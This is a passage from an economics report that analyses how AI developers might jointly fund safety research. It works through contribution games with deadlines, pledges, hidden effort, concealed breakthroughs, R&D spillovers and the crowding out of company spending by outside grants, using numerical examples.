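Now give the final turn to firm 1 instead. Firm 1 will pay whatever is missing, up to 60, so firm 2 pays 40 and leaves 60. This time firm 2 gains 40 and firm 1 gains nothing, although firm 1 still values the research less. So the firm with the final turn pays its whole valuation, whichever firm it is, and the other firm pays the rest and takes the entire joint gain. (If the project costs less than the final firm's valuation, that firm pays for all of it and keeps the difference.)

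The end date changes what a firm loses by refusing to pay. In the endless game, a firm that refuses loses only the time until its next turn, so the firm that loses more from delay gives in. On the final turn, a firm that refuses loses the research itself, so it would rather pay any amount up to its valuation, regardless of how much the other firm values the research. Before the final turn, a firm loses nothing by waiting, so firm 2's higher valuation no longer gives it a reason to give in.

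Yu (2018), in *Bargaining and contribution games with deadlines*, also finds that an approaching deadline gives the final contributor a stronger incentive to complete the project, which weakens its position. (The economist Hal Varian found a comparable advantage to moving first for continuous goods.) A developer would therefore want to give up its final turn, for example by fixing its research budget before the joint fund closes. If both developers did this and their payments fell short of the cost, the project would fail.

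### Near and distant end dates

When there is both discounting and an end date, each can put pressure on a different firm to pay. *Contribution games with asymmetric agents* (2022) analyses this combination by generalising Admati and Perry's model so that one player has the deadline turn and the players get different rewards. In equilibrium the project ends either in the first few turns or at the deadline, and a slight change in circumstances can greatly change when it ends.

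The two-firm example behaves much the same way. In the table, the cost is again 100 and δ is 0.9. Firm 1, which has the lower valuation, has the final turn. Gains are valued as of the first turn.

| Turns available | Payments | Firm 1 gains | Firm 2 gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (firm 2 starts) | Firm 2 pays 40 on turn 3, firm 1 pays 60 on turn 4 | 0 | 25.9 |
| 6 (firm 2 starts) | Firm 2 pays 24.3, firm 1 pays 54, firm 2 pays 21.7 | 0 | 22.9 |
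| 11 (firm 1 starts) | Firm 1 pays 51, firm 2 pays 49 | 3.0 | 27.9 |
| 31 (firm 1 starts) | Firm 1 pays 23.8, firm 2 pays 76.2 | 30.2 | 3.4 |
| No end date (firm 1 starts) | Firm 1 pays 20, firm 2 pays 80 | 34 | 0 |

With four turns, firm 2 waits for the deadline to put pressure on firm 1, and the project ends on the last possible turn. With six turns, waiting that long would gain firm 2 only 21. It does better by paying 24.3 immediately, just enough to make firm 1 willing to pay 54 on the next turn. The project then ends on turn 3, so adding two turns makes it finish earlier.

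As the end date moves further away, firm 2's greater loss from delay starts to matter more than firm 1's final turn. Firm 1 begins to gain once there are eleven turns, and with 31 turns the outcome is close to that of the endless game. The number of turns required depends on the firms' patience. If δ were 0.99 instead of 0.9, firm 1 would need at least 73 turns to gain anything, which is six years of monthly decisions. Large companies are probably at least that patient from month to month, so in a joint fund that closes within a year or two, the final turn should matter more than which developer values the research more.

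However, a developer may not know which firm will have the final turn. Real companies do not alternate on a schedule, and a firm that can still pay an hour before closing effectively has the final turn. If several firms can do so, the last round is in effect simultaneous, and it can be an equilibrium for none of them to pay.

### Pledging the final payment

In both the endless game and the game with an end date, one firm loses out because it cannot limit what it will pay. Samejima examines a remedy for the endless game. Before the first turn, a firm can make a binding pledge to pay a set amount once that amount is enough to complete the project. It can still make ordinary payments on its turns.

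Suppose only firm 2 can make such a pledge. It pledges 40, which leaves 60 unfunded. Firm 1 pays the 60 on its first turn, and the pledge completes the project. Firm 1 gains nothing and firm 2 gains 40. Without the pledge, firm 2 paid 80 and gained nothing.

Firm 2 can reverse the two firms' positions by promising to pay 40 of the 80 it would gain from completion. It then has only 40 left to gain, while firm 1 still has 60. Firm 1 now loses more from each turn of delay, so it cannot credibly hold out. Firm 2 still makes the final payment, but it takes the whole joint gain. Paying last therefore harms only a firm that cannot commit itself beforehand.

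If only firm 1 can pledge, it promises 20 and waits for firm 2 to pay 80. Its gain rises from 34 to 36 because it pays its 20 at completion instead of a turn earlier. If both firms can pledge, they share the gain much more evenly. Samejima shows that the firm that moves second gets (V₁ + V₂ − K)/(1 + δ) and the firm that moves first gets δ times as much. In the example, firm 2 pledges about 59, and firm 1 pledges about 39 and pays another 2 on the first turn. Firm 1 gains about 19 and firm 2 about 21, and the two shares become equal as δ approaches 1.

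Pledges also let the firms complete the project that costs 137. Without pledges, it failed because firm 1 had to pay 57 a turn before it received anything. A pledged payment falls due only at completion, when the research is worth the full 60 to firm 1. Samejima shows that the firms complete every worthwhile project in equilibrium, whether one or both of them can pledge.

A pledge of this kind does not help if an end date is close. In the game without discounting, if firm 2 has the final turn and has pledged 40, it would still pay up to 40 more on that turn to avoid losing the research. (This extension is not in Samejima's paper.) Firm 1 foresees this and pays only 20, so firm 2 again pays 80 in total. To protect itself, firm 2 would have to commit to paying nothing beyond its pledge, and firm 1 would then have to pay 60. A developer that offers to complete a joint fund should therefore set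 a maximum by contract, because the other firms will not take the maximum seriously if the developer can raise it at will.

An organiser can create a similar limit for everyone. *Contribute once! Full efficiency in a dynamic contribution game* (Tajika, 2019) studies games with a fixed number of periods in which each player may contribute any amount, but only once. If players could contribute repeatedly, these games would have both efficient and inefficient equilibria. When there are at least as many periods as players, the one-payment rule makes every equilibrium efficient, and the players complete the project in the first period.

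The two-firm example suggests why this works. Suppose both firms were expected to pay nothing. Firm 1 could pay slightly more than 20 in the first period, and nobody could then ask it for more. Firm 2 would finish the project for slightly less than 80 rather than lose it, so paying nothing is not an equilibrium. If firm 1 were allowed to pay again, firm 2 might hold back in the hope that firm 1 would. The rule has a drawback for AI developers, because it also stops them from paying in instalments and checking on the research in between.

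### Several similar firms

In the models so far, each firm has been the only one of its kind, but a real fund might involve two large developers with similar interests and several smaller ones. Iaryczower and colleagues model this with two groups. The members of a group are identical, but the groups can differ in how much they value the project and how often their members can contribute. On each turn, one randomly selected member can pay any amount. Costs are linear, there is no end date, and the project is worth nothing until it is finished.

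If each group has only one member, the players finish the project in at most two payments, as in Compte and Jehiel's game. If the groups are larger, the players again contribute in small steps. A member of a larger group is willing to pay less on its own turn because chance may select a similar member on the next turn, whereas Firm 2 in the two-firm example had no similar firm to wait for. Iaryczower and colleagues attribute the small steps mainly to this free-riding within a group.

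Free-riding between groups instead makes one group stop paying altogether. Near the end of the project, any member of the keener group finishes it as soon as they are randomly selected. Members of the other group can rely on this, so they make small payments if little is missing and none if more is missing. A large project breaks up into a series of such stretches, with the groups taking turns to do most or all of the paying.

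The two groups take turns because being active is expensive. The further the project is from completion, the less the active group expects to gain, because of both the delay and the payments it still has to make, while the inactive group's expected gain falls only because of the delay. Far enough from completion, the inactive group has more to gain from progress, and the roles switch. Which group finishes the project depends on how much each values it, while the pattern of earlier turns depends on the size of the groups and how often their members get a turn.

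This way of working is slow, and the expected delay grows faster than the size of the project. Some worthwhile projects also fail even when the members are almost perfectly patient, which does not happen when each group has one member. Suppose four identical developers each value a facility at 40, or 160 in total. In the equilibrium that Iaryczower and colleagues consider, they complete it only if it costs less than 40, its value to one of them. Rouillon (2017) finds the same limit in a draft paper, *Dynamic contribution to a Public Good with Constant Returns to Scale Technology*, using a model where everyone can contribute continuously, provided the group is large enough. In smaller groups the limit is lower, because the model caps how fast each member can contribute. Groups of either kind give up some worthwhile projects and usually take too long to complete the others.

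The four developers could complete more expensive projects if they formed two pairs with even slightly different valuations. By Iaryczower and colleagues' formula, the maximum cost would be about 52 when δ is 0.9. Two groups also complete sufficiently large projects faster than one uniform group, because their larger payments make up for the turns on which nobody pays. Iaryczower and colleagues suggest that a manager could use small rewards to split a uniform team in two. The organiser of a joint fund might do something similar by giving two of the developers slightly earlier access to the results.

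The improvement from 40 to 52 is modest for a facility that is worth 160, and the 100-unit facility of the previous section would still get no funding. In that section, simultaneous rounds could sustain full funding because everyone stopped paying after a missed instalment. In Iaryczower and colleagues' equilibrium, members consider only how much is missing, not who failed to pay, so nobody can threaten to stop in response to a missed instalment. Their alternating pattern also disappears if members can respond to one another almost immediately.

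## Theory: deadlines when effort is hidden and success uncertain

The models so far suit a bridge or a testing facility, where every firm can see what the others have paid and enough money finishes the job. Research often differs in both respects. A developer can assign five researchers to a joint project but keep them busy with product work, and its partners may never find out. Even honest work may produce nothing, because the problem may have no solution. A firm that sees no results therefore can't tell whether its partner has been idle, unlucky or working on something impossible.

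### Waiting for the other firm to try

Suppose two firms can each make one attempt at a safety problem. An attempt costs 2 and succeeds with probability 0.5, independently of the other firm's attempt. A success by either firm is worth 10 to each firm, and the discount factor δ is 0.9 from one date to the next.

If the firms can try only today, both do. An attempt raises the chance of a success from 50% to 75% if the partner also tries, and from zero to 50% if the partner does not. It is therefore worth at least 2.5 to the firm that makes it, which is more than its cost of 2. Each firm's expected gain is 0.75 × 10 − 2 = 5.5.

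If the firms can also try tomorrow, one can wait to see whether its partner succeeds. Suppose the partner tries today. Half the time it succeeds, and the waiting firm gets 10 without trying. Otherwise the waiting firm tries tomorrow, which is worth 0.9 × (5 − 2) = 2.7 today. Waiting is therefore worth 5 + 0.5 × 2.7 = 6.35, compared with 5.5 from trying today. But if both firms wait, each gains only 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95. The table shows what one firm gains in each case.

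| | Partner tries today | Partner waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm tries today | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Firm waits | 6.35 | 4.95 |

Each firm wants to do the opposite of what its partner does. In the symmetric equilibrium, each tries today with probability about 0.26 and gains about 5.3. More than half the time, neither tries today. The firms still solve the problem 75% of the time, because any attempt not made today takes place tomorrow, so they lose only from the delay. Closing the project after today would prevent the delay and raise each firm's gain to 5.5.

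However, a deadline does not always help. If one firm tries today and the other waits, their total gain is 11.6, compared with 11 when both try today, because they save the cost of the second attempt whenever the first succeeds. This arrangement is also an equilibrium, but each firm would rather be the one that waits. They could settle who waits by contract, with the waiting firm paying the other 0.55 so that each gains 5.8. *Procrastination in teams and contract design* (Weinschenk, 2016) similarly finds, in a more general model, that deadlines do not benefit a team whose members can adjust their efforts frequently and design contracts optimally. Being able to treat members differently is central to such contracts.

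A deadline is also less effective in a larger group. With four developers and only one date, a third attempt would raise the chance of success from 75% to 87.5%. That is worth 5 to the four together but only 1.25 to the developer paying for it, so two developers try and two free-ride. The deadline stops developers from waiting, but it gives them no reason to consider how much their work benefits the others.

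The example also limits each firm to one attempt. If both could try on both dates, each would gain about 6.0 in the symmetric equilibrium, because the second date would bring more attempts as well as delay. A deadline of today would then reduce each firm's gain by 0.5.

### Growing pessimism

In the example, a failed attempt reveals nothing about the next one. But when nobody knows whether a problem can be solved, each failure makes a solution seem less likely. Suppose the firms start by putting the chance that the problem is solvable at 75%, and an attempt at a solvable problem succeeds two times in three. The first attempt then has a 50% chance of success, as before. If it fails, the firms lower the chance that the problem is solvable to 50%, and the next attempt has a 33% chance of success. After a second failure, these chances fall to 25% and 17%. A third attempt would be worth 1.7 to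 each firm and cost 2, so neither would pay for it, even though it would be worth 3.3 to them together.

*Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) studies this situation in continuous time. Partners cannot see each other's effort, and the first success by anyone ends the project. Free-riding leads partners to work less and to postpone their work, since another partner may succeed in the meantime. As time passes without a success, they become more pessimistic and work less. They never stop completely, because they can reduce their effort gradually instead of choosing between full effort and none. Adding partners lengthens the expected delay before a success.

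A deadline helps in this model because it makes postponement riskier. Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014), in *Delay and Deadlines*, attribute the benefit to learning. The partners work too little, so they are slow to find out whether the project is feasible, and a deadline speeds this up by increasing their effort. If they already know it is feasible and can see each other's successes, a deadline still makes them work harder near the end but does not make them better off overall.

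Bonatti and Hörner also find that better monitoring does not necessarily help. If a firm can see that its partner has done little, it has less reason to attribute the lack of a result to the difficulty of the problem. It stays more optimistic and works more later, which rewards the partner for doing little. Detailed progress reports could therefore discourage effort on a joint project with an uncertain outcome, unless a contract attaches penalties to them.

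### Hiding success near the deadline

A firm may also hide its results. Campbell and colleagues study two partners who know that a project can succeed but may keep their successes secret. Either partner can end the project at any time by putting the results to use. The first breakthrough is worth more than the second, so a partner who learns that the other has succeeded stops working. A successful partner may therefore say nothing, hoping for a second breakthrough.

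To see how this works, suppose a firm working at full effort makes a breakthrough once every five months on average, at a cost of 1 per month. The first breakthrough is worth 10 to each firm, and the second adds 4. Each month before the firms adopt the results costs each of them 0.1. A month's full effort is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to a firm if its partner has failed so far, but only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 if the partner has secretly succeeded. Let φ be the probability that the partner has not yet succeeded. A firm is willing to work until the deadline if, at that point,

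0.2 × [10φ + 4(1 − φ)] ≥ 1

This holds as long as φ is at least 1/6. If both firms work at full effort until they succeed, φ falls to 1/6 after about nine months. With a deadline of nine months or less, each firm therefore works at full effort until it has a breakthrough or reaches the deadline. A firm that succeeds early stops working and keeps quiet about its success until the deadline.

Extending the deadline beyond nine months does not increase the expected amount of work until the deadline passes 33 months. Until then, the firms spread the same expected work over a longer period, and each extra month costs them 0.1. With a deadline more than 33 months away, staying silent from the start would cost a successful firm more than the 3.3 it can expect from a second breakthrough, so the project begins with a phase in which the firms reveal and use any success immediately. In this phase they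 work at only 10% of full effort. At that level, the possibility that the partner succeeds first makes postponing work save as much as it costs in delay.

Nine months is the best deadline in this example. Each firm gains about 7.4, compared with 5.0 if the deadline is more than 33 months away. If the firms could see each other's successes, no deadline would bring them more than 5.0, and they would work at full effort only in the last three months. Campbell and colleagues show that, in their model generally, partners with an optimal deadline do better when they can hide their successes, because a firm has more reason to seek a breakthrough that it can keep to itself for a while. If the deadline is too short and a second breakthrough is not worth the effort it takes, partners do better when successes are visible.

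Secrecy is also wasteful. With the nine-month deadline, there is a 49% chance that by the sixth month both firms have succeeded, stopped working and begun waiting for each other. The model includes only the partners' own losses from delay. If the breakthrough were a method for making deployed AI models safer, the public would also bear the risk during the delay, and a rule requiring prompt disclosure might be worth some loss of effort.

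### Projects that advance step by step

In Bonatti and Hörner's model, the partners could succeed at any moment, and they lose hope as time passes. *Projects and Team Dynamics* (Georgiadis 2014) instead models a project that must cover a known distance to completion. Effort is hidden and chance affects progress, but everyone can see how far the project has come. The partners are rewarded only at completion, so they work harder as it gets closer. One partner's work today therefore encourages the others to work more later, whereas in Bonatti and Hörner's model it gives them a reason to work less.

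This result holds without a deadline, but only if firms are somewhat impatient. The only reason to work now is to finish sooner, and a perfectly patient firm would not care when the project finished. In a larger group, each firm has more opportunity to free-ride but also expects an earlier finish. Far from completion, the earlier finish matters more, so each firm works harder than it would in a smaller group. Near completion, each firm works less, and sometimes even the group's total effort is lower than a smaller group's. If each firm's reward does not depend on the number of partners, as with a safety method that all can use, every firm gains from having more partners.

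A shared testing facility with visible milestones probably fits Georgiadis's model better, while an open question in alignment fits Bonatti and Hörner's. Some research falls between the two. Suppose the firms know that exactly one of ten candidate methods works. The first test has a 10% chance of success, but after five failures the next one has a 20% chance. *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines* (Külpmann, 2025) models projects where nobody knows how much work is needed, and where past failures can make the next unit of work either more or less likely to succeed. If success becomes more likely, earlier work encourages the partners and partly offsets free-riding. If it becomes less likely, earlier work discourages them. An organiser might therefore define success as having checked every plausible method, so that each failure still brings the project closer to its goal.

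Külpmann also finds that effort always rises just before the deadline. In the model, the cost of effort grows with its square, so partners prefer to spread their work evenly. As time runs out without a success, they have to fit the work they still consider worthwhile into a shorter period. This rush occurs even in the plan that is best for the group, so an organiser who sees most of the work arrive in the final month can't conclude that the firms were free-riding before. The level of effort is better evidence, though harder to observe. If past work does not affect the chance of success, each of four firms works only a quarter as hard at the deadline as would be best for the group.

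### Uncertain end dates

A firm may not know whether it will still have the opportunity to try tomorrow, perhaps because a rival's release could make the research useless. In the two-firm example with one attempt each, if the probability of losing the opportunity overnight is at least 63%, waiting is no longer worthwhile and both firms try today, as they would under a fixed deadline.

A smaller risk is less useful. At 20%, each firm tries today with probability 0.59 instead of 0.26, but its gain falls slightly, from 5.3 to 5.2. The firms act sooner on average, but sometimes they both wait and lose the opportunity altogether. The risk makes them better off only if it is above about 44%. Vague warnings that time may be short can therefore speed up research without benefiting the firms that pay for it. (The public might still benefit if it bears most of the harm from delay.)

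In the repeated contribution game, an uncertain end prevented unravelling because firms could threaten to stop giving. Such threats work less well when effort is hidden. *Partnerships, Imperfect Monitoring and Outside Options* (Crosetto, Gaudeul and Riener, 2012) analyses a partnership that ends after each round with a fixed probability. The partners see whether their project succeeded, but not how much the other contributed. To discourage free-riding, they have to respond to failures, even though some are due to bad luck.

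In the example, a quarter of rounds fail even if both firms make an attempt every time, and half fail if only one does. Suppose the firms agree to stop cooperating for a while after two failures in a row. This would happen 25% of the time after two rounds in which one firm was idle, and 6% of the time after two rounds in which both worked. Crosetto and colleagues therefore say that cooperation can last only most of the time. Both partners must also know exactly which results trigger a breakdown and how long it will last. Developers who could talk to each other might agree on such a rule, but Crosetto and colleagues doubt that partners who cannot communicate would.

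### End dates that the firms can postpone

If the two firms in the example announce that today is the only date but neither makes an attempt, they would reopen the project tomorrow, because reopening it would be worth 5.5 to each and closing it would bring them nothing. Both can foresee this today, so they behave as if there were two dates from the start, and each gains 5.3 instead of 5.5.

Georgiadis (2017), in *Deadlines and Infrequent Monitoring in the Dynamic Provision of Public Goods*, proposes a remedy for projects that advance gradually. If partners can watch the project's progress, a shorter deadline can make them work harder, but they do too much of their work early because early progress encourages the others. They work efficiently only if nobody checks progress before the deadline and the deadline is set for the date when a well-run project would finish. Since the partners would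 want to renegotiate a missed deadline, Georgiadis suggests committing to a schedule of inspections instead, with the first on that date and the second a good deal later. Partners who miss the first inspection can continue, but they have to wait until the second to have the project approved, so the first acts as a self-enforcing deadline.

In the two-firm example, the gap must be at least 11 periods. The next opportunity to try then has such a low discounted value that both firms try today, even though nobody has threatened to close the project. An outside funder could create such a gap by reviewing applications only once a year. The firms would find this harder to arrange themselves, because after a failure they would both want an earlier date.

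Partners can also change what counts as finished. Bowen, Georgiadis and Lambert (2019), in *Collective Choice in Dynamic Public Good Provision*, mention the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations, which was due to end in 1990 but continued until 1994. In their model, two partners choose the scale of a project, and a larger project takes more work but is worth more. The more efficient partner, for which effort is less burdensome relative to its stake, does more of the work, and its share grows as the project nears completion. It therefore prefers a smaller project than the other partner, and its preferred scale shrinks over time while the other's grows. If they cannot commit to a scale at the start, the more efficient partner effectively decides when to stop, even if the formal rules require unanimity. A large developer could similarly declare a joint evaluation method good enough while smaller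 partners still wanted to extend it.

In *Project Design with Limited Commitment and Teams* (Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang, 2013), a manager can commit to a project's requirements only when the team is close to meeting them, and has an incentive to add more as the work advances. A fixed deadline is therefore not enough if the organiser of a joint fund can still change what the researchers have to deliver by then.

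### When research gets cheaper

So far, an attempt has cost the same on either date. But safety research may become cheaper if better AI tools take over part of the work, which would make waiting more attractive. Suppose an attempt in the two-firm example costs 2 today but only 1 tomorrow. Each firm then gains more by waiting than by trying today, whether its partner tries today (6.8 against 5.5) or waits (5.85 against 5.25). Both firms therefore wait, and each gains 5.85. A deadline of today would force them to pay the higher price and leave each with 5.5.

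Both firms wait if the cost falls by more than a sixth, but the saving makes up for the delay only if the cost falls by more than about 30%. If the fall is between a sixth and about 30%, each firm does best to wait, given what its partner does, but both would be better off with a deadline. Even when the cost falls by half, the best plan is for one firm to try today and the other to wait. They would then gain 12.05 in total instead of 11.7, but neither wants to try first.

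The case for waiting also depends on the risk that the research will come too late to be useful. If that risk is 10% for research done tomorrow, two firms that wait gain about 5.3 each, even with the cost cut in half, and a deadline of today would be better for them. An organiser deciding whether to set an early deadline must therefore compare how fast research is getting cheaper with how fast the time to use it is running out, and both rates are hard to estimate.

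## Theory: firms that value the research differently or compete with each other

When two firms took turns paying for a threshold project with no end date, the firm that valued the project more could end up paying the full amount it was worth to them. Continuous goods produce a similar pattern for a simpler reason. They have no threshold to reach, so each firm keeps paying until another dollar buys research worth less than a dollar to it, and the firm that values the research more reaches that point later.

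### The firm with most at stake

The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that, in a small group, the member with the most at stake will carry a disproportionate share of the cost. Olson and Zeckhauser applied this to military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) and supported it with data from NATO and the United Nations.

Suppose total research spending of G million dollars is worth 60 ln G million dollars to a larger developer and 30 ln G million to a smaller one. (With logarithms, each doubling of G adds the same amount, about $42 million for the larger firm and $21 million for the smaller.) Another dollar of spending is worth 60/G dollars to the larger firm and 30/G to the smaller, so the larger firm wants a total of $60 million and the smaller wants $30 million. If they decide at the same time, the larger firm pays the full $60 million and the smaller pays nothing,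 because at that total another dollar is worth only 50 cents to the smaller firm. The smaller firm still gets a third of the combined benefit. The best total for the two together is $90 million, where another dollar is worth exactly a dollar to them jointly.

The larger firm cannot avoid this by threatening to pay nothing. If the smaller firm paid 30, another dollar would still be worth two dollars to the larger firm, so it would add 30 anyway.

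*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) shows that a game of this kind has exactly one equilibrium under very weak assumptions, whereas a threshold project usually has several. It also shows that a small redistribution of wealth among the contributors does not change the total they give. For example, suppose two firms have budgets of 60 each, and each firm's payoff is the amount it keeps for its own products multiplied by total research spending. Each firm then does best to give until the amount it keeps equals total research spending. Both give 20, so the total is 40 and each keeps 40. If 10 moves from the second firm's budget to the first's, the first gives 30, the second gives 10, and the total is still 40.

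Shifting money between the firms changes total research funding only if one of them stops contributing. With budgets of 90 and 30, the first firm gives 45 and the second gives nothing. That is slightly more than two firms with budgets of 60 would give together, which fits Olson's view that unequal groups are more likely to provide themselves with a collective good.

### Announcing a contribution first

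Now suppose one firm announces its payment first and cannot add to it later. If the larger firm goes first and pays nothing, the smaller firm will pay 30. The larger firm gets half as much research, but it no longer has to spend 60.

| Order | Larger firm pays | Smaller firm pays | Larger firm gains | Smaller firm gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both at once | 60 | 0 | 186 | 123 |
| Larger firm first | 0 | 30 | 204 | 72 |
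| Smaller firm first | 60 | 0 | 186 | 123 |

Hal Varian analysed this game in 1994 and showed that total funding is never higher when firms contribute in sequence than when they contribute simultaneously. In the example, moving in sequence halves the total. With logarithmic benefits, a larger firm that moves first prefers to free-ride as long as its benefit is less than about 2.7 times the smaller firm's. If its benefit were 90 ln G, it would pay 90 even when it moved first.

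The larger firm also has to make its refusal binding, for example by closing its budget. If it can still pay after the smaller firm has paid 30, it will want to add another 30, and a smaller firm that expects this will give nothing.

A firm that hopes to free-ride by going first must also be fairly sure how much its partner values the research. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the smaller firm's benefit is only 5 ln G, in which case it would pay 5 instead of 30. The larger firm's expected gain from paying nothing then falls to about 183, so it pays 60 instead. *On sequential and simultaneous contributions under incomplete information* (2011) finds that when valuations are private, firms moving in sequence may give more in total, on average, than firms moving simultaneously. AI developers' valuations are private, so Varian's result probably overstates the danger of letting a large developer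 go first.

People also resist being exploited. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment on Varian's game, which confirmed that total contributions are lower when people contribute in sequence. But some late contributors punished a low first contribution by giving less than was best for themselves, so early contributors gave more than predicted and had no advantage from going first.

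An organiser who can choose the order should let the firm with less at stake go first. An auction for first place would produce the same order, because going first instead of second is worth 51 to that firm and only 18 to the other. The total would then be 60.

To reach 90, the firms have to split the cost of the last dollar in the same proportion as its benefit, two to one. Under a scheme Varian proposed for this, each firm first names the share of the other's spending it will refund. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the larger firm refunds two thirds of the smaller firm's spending and the smaller firm refunds a third of the larger firm's. Total spending is then 90, with the larger firm bearing 60 and the smaller 30. The larger firm gains about 24 more than when the firms chose their spending simultaneously, but the smaller firm gains about 18 less, because it paid nothing in that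 case. The smaller firm would therefore oppose the scheme unless the larger firm compensated it.

### Disagreement about how much to do

Firms that share the work can disagree about when it is finished. In the model by Bowen and colleagues, the more efficient partner wants a smaller project because its larger share of the work outweighs its larger stake. Suppose a testing programme with Q tests is worth 6Q to a large developer and 3Q to a small one, and costs Q²/20. If the large developer bears four fifths of the cost, it wants 75 tests and the small one wants 150, while 90 would be best for the two together.

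If the large developer's share of the remaining work rises to nine tenths as the programme goes on, its preferred number falls to 67 and the small developer's rises to 300. (Bowen and colleagues derive the shares from the partners' choices of effort, while the example simply assumes them.)

The project's scale therefore depends on who has the right to decide it. If the partners can commit to a scale at the start, a partner with sole control chooses its own ideal, while partners who must agree settle somewhere between their two ideals. If they cannot commit, the project is always too small when the efficient partner decides. When the other partner decides, or both must agree, the best scale is one of several possible outcomes. Giving the small developer a formal veto therefore makes the best scale possible but not certain.

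Payments between the partners work better still. With them, the partners in Bowen and colleagues' model can reach the best scale under every decision rule. In the example, the small developer would pay the large one to run more tests than the 75 it would choose alone.

### When competitors benefit too

A firm that competes with the other contributors also has to consider how the research affects them. Take the project from the first section that costs 24 and is worth 10 to each of four developers. Suppose the method makes models cheaper to run, and competition forces each firm to pass on 5 of its 10 to customers through lower prices. Each firm's net valuation is then 5. The four firms together value the project at 20, which is less than it costs, so they will not fund it, even though customers would gain another 20.

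Shared risk has the opposite effect, because each firm is safer when its rivals adopt the method. If that protection is worth 3 to each firm, its net valuation rises to 8 and the project is worth 32 to the group.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, work out what competition does to research spending in a market with two firms. Each firm first chooses how much research to do and then how much to produce. The price is a − bQ, where Q is total output. A firm's cost per unit is A − xᵢ − βxⱼ, where xᵢ is the saving from its own research and xⱼ the saving its rival's research brings the rival. The spillover β is the fraction of that saving the firm gets for free. Research costs γx²/2, so each further saving is more expensive than the last.

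If the firms choose their research separately, each chooses

x* = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If they choose it together to maximise their joint profit, but go on competing in the market, each chooses

x̂ = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The two are equal when 2 − β = 1 + β, so β = 0.5. Joint research is larger when β is above 0.5 and smaller when it is below.

This is because a firm's research lowers its rival's costs through the spillover, but also takes sales from the rival by making the firm more competitive. In this model, the two effects cancel when β is one half. If β is smaller, each firm's research harms its rival on balance, so firms that care about joint profit agree to do less of it. If β is larger, the research helps the rival on balance. A firm deciding alone ignores that benefit, so firms do more research when they cooperate.

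Suppose a is 100, A is 60, b is 1 and γ is 4. The table shows how much each firm's own research saves per unit of output, including the amount that would be best for firms and customers together.

| Spillover β | Firms decide separately | Firms decide research jointly | Best for firms and customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 15.1 |

Cooperation cuts each firm's research spending from about 41 to 17 with the small spillover, but raises it from 18 to 48 with the large one. The firms' profits rise in both cases, so their willingness to form a research partnership is not evidence that it will produce more research.

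With the large spillover, if they also coordinated output, they would do even more research (5.6 each), because they would keep more of the benefit. But they would sell fewer units than if they had never cooperated. This is an argument for letting competitors share research while competition law stops them from agreeing on prices or output.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's (1990) correction to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers* reversed their original ranking for small spillovers, where firms that do not cooperate at all do more research than firms under either form of cooperation. They also write that general research spills over more than work on a specific product, and that members of a partnership can raise β among themselves by sharing results, up to β = 1 with perfect communication.

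That last point weakens the one-half rule. Suppose the spillover is 0.2 while the firms work separately, but a joint laboratory raises it to 1. Each firm's saving from its own research then rises from 4.5 to 5.7, whereas it would fall to 2.9 if the firms cooperated and the spillover stayed at 0.2. So a partnership that only coordinates budgets may reduce research, but sharing all findings as well may increase it, even if little leaked out before.

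Safety research that customers value, such as work on hallucination, fits this model reasonably well. Research that only makes a catastrophe less likely does not harm a rival by taking its customers, so firms that decide jointly should spend more on it than firms that decide separately, whatever the level of spillover. The analysis is, in the 1988 paper's words, "very partial", and the spillover threshold of one half depends on its assumptions about costs and demand.

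### Do accidents make results worth sharing?

Some observers expect AI developers to share safety results even while they keep capability research secret. When a model can't do a task, the customer can try a rival's model and see that it works. Serious safety failures are rare, so after one happens, a rival can't easily show that its own model is any safer, and the customer may turn away from AI altogether, which hurts the other companies too.

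Suppose each of four developers has a 10% chance of a serious accident in a year, and a new method halves that chance. An accident costs every other developer 20 in lost trust but also sends each of them customers worth 8. A firm that gives the method to its three rivals then gains 3 × 0.05 × (20 − 8) = 1.8 a year. If the others instead lost 8 and gained 20 from each accident, sharing would cost the firm 1.8 a year.

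The strongest objection is that much safety work is also product work. Training a model not to refuse harmless requests counts as safety research, but any customer can compare two models on it in a few minutes, so a company that does it well has a reason to keep its methods secret. (Others reply that safety research is no longer used mainly for this kind of work.) The argument for sharing is therefore most convincing for research on rare accidents that customers would blame on the whole industry.

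A firm may also be willing to share a method but not to pay for it. If an accident of its own would cost a firm 60, the method is worth 4.8 a year to it: 3 from its own protection and 1.8 from its rivals' use of it. The four firms together gain 19.2 a year. Each would happily publish the method once it existed, but would still prefer another firm to pay for it.

### Does outside money replace the firms' own?

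A company that cares only about profit will spend on safety until another dollar spent there would earn no more than a dollar spent on capability research. If a philanthropist or government pays for work the company would otherwise have funded, the company can move its own money elsewhere. In the first example of this section, an outside grant of 20 leads the larger firm to cut its payment from 60 to 40. The total stays at 60, so the grant in effect goes to the larger firm, which may spend it on building more capable models.

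How much of the firms' own research spending a grant displaces depends on what limits that spending. For the two developers with fixed budgets of 60, who gave 20 each, a grant of 10 raises total research from 40 to about 43. With four such developers, it would raise the total by only 2. Large companies that can borrow or sell shares are probably closer to the first example, where firms cut their own spending by the full amount of the grant.

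A grant displaces the least company spending where firms would spend little or nothing without it. If a line of research is worth 5 ln G to the only company interested in it, the company would have spent 5 on its own, so a grant of 50 can displace at most 5. The neglected areas in Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers may be areas where companies would spend this little. Donors can therefore avoid most displacement by not funding work that a company would soon do anyway.

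A donor can also make its grant depend on what a firm pays. Suppose it offers the larger firm 50 cents for every dollar the firm pays. Each dollar of research then costs the firm about 67 cents, so the firm wants a total of 90. The firm pays 60 and the donor pays 30, whereas an unconditional grant of 30 would leave the total at 60.

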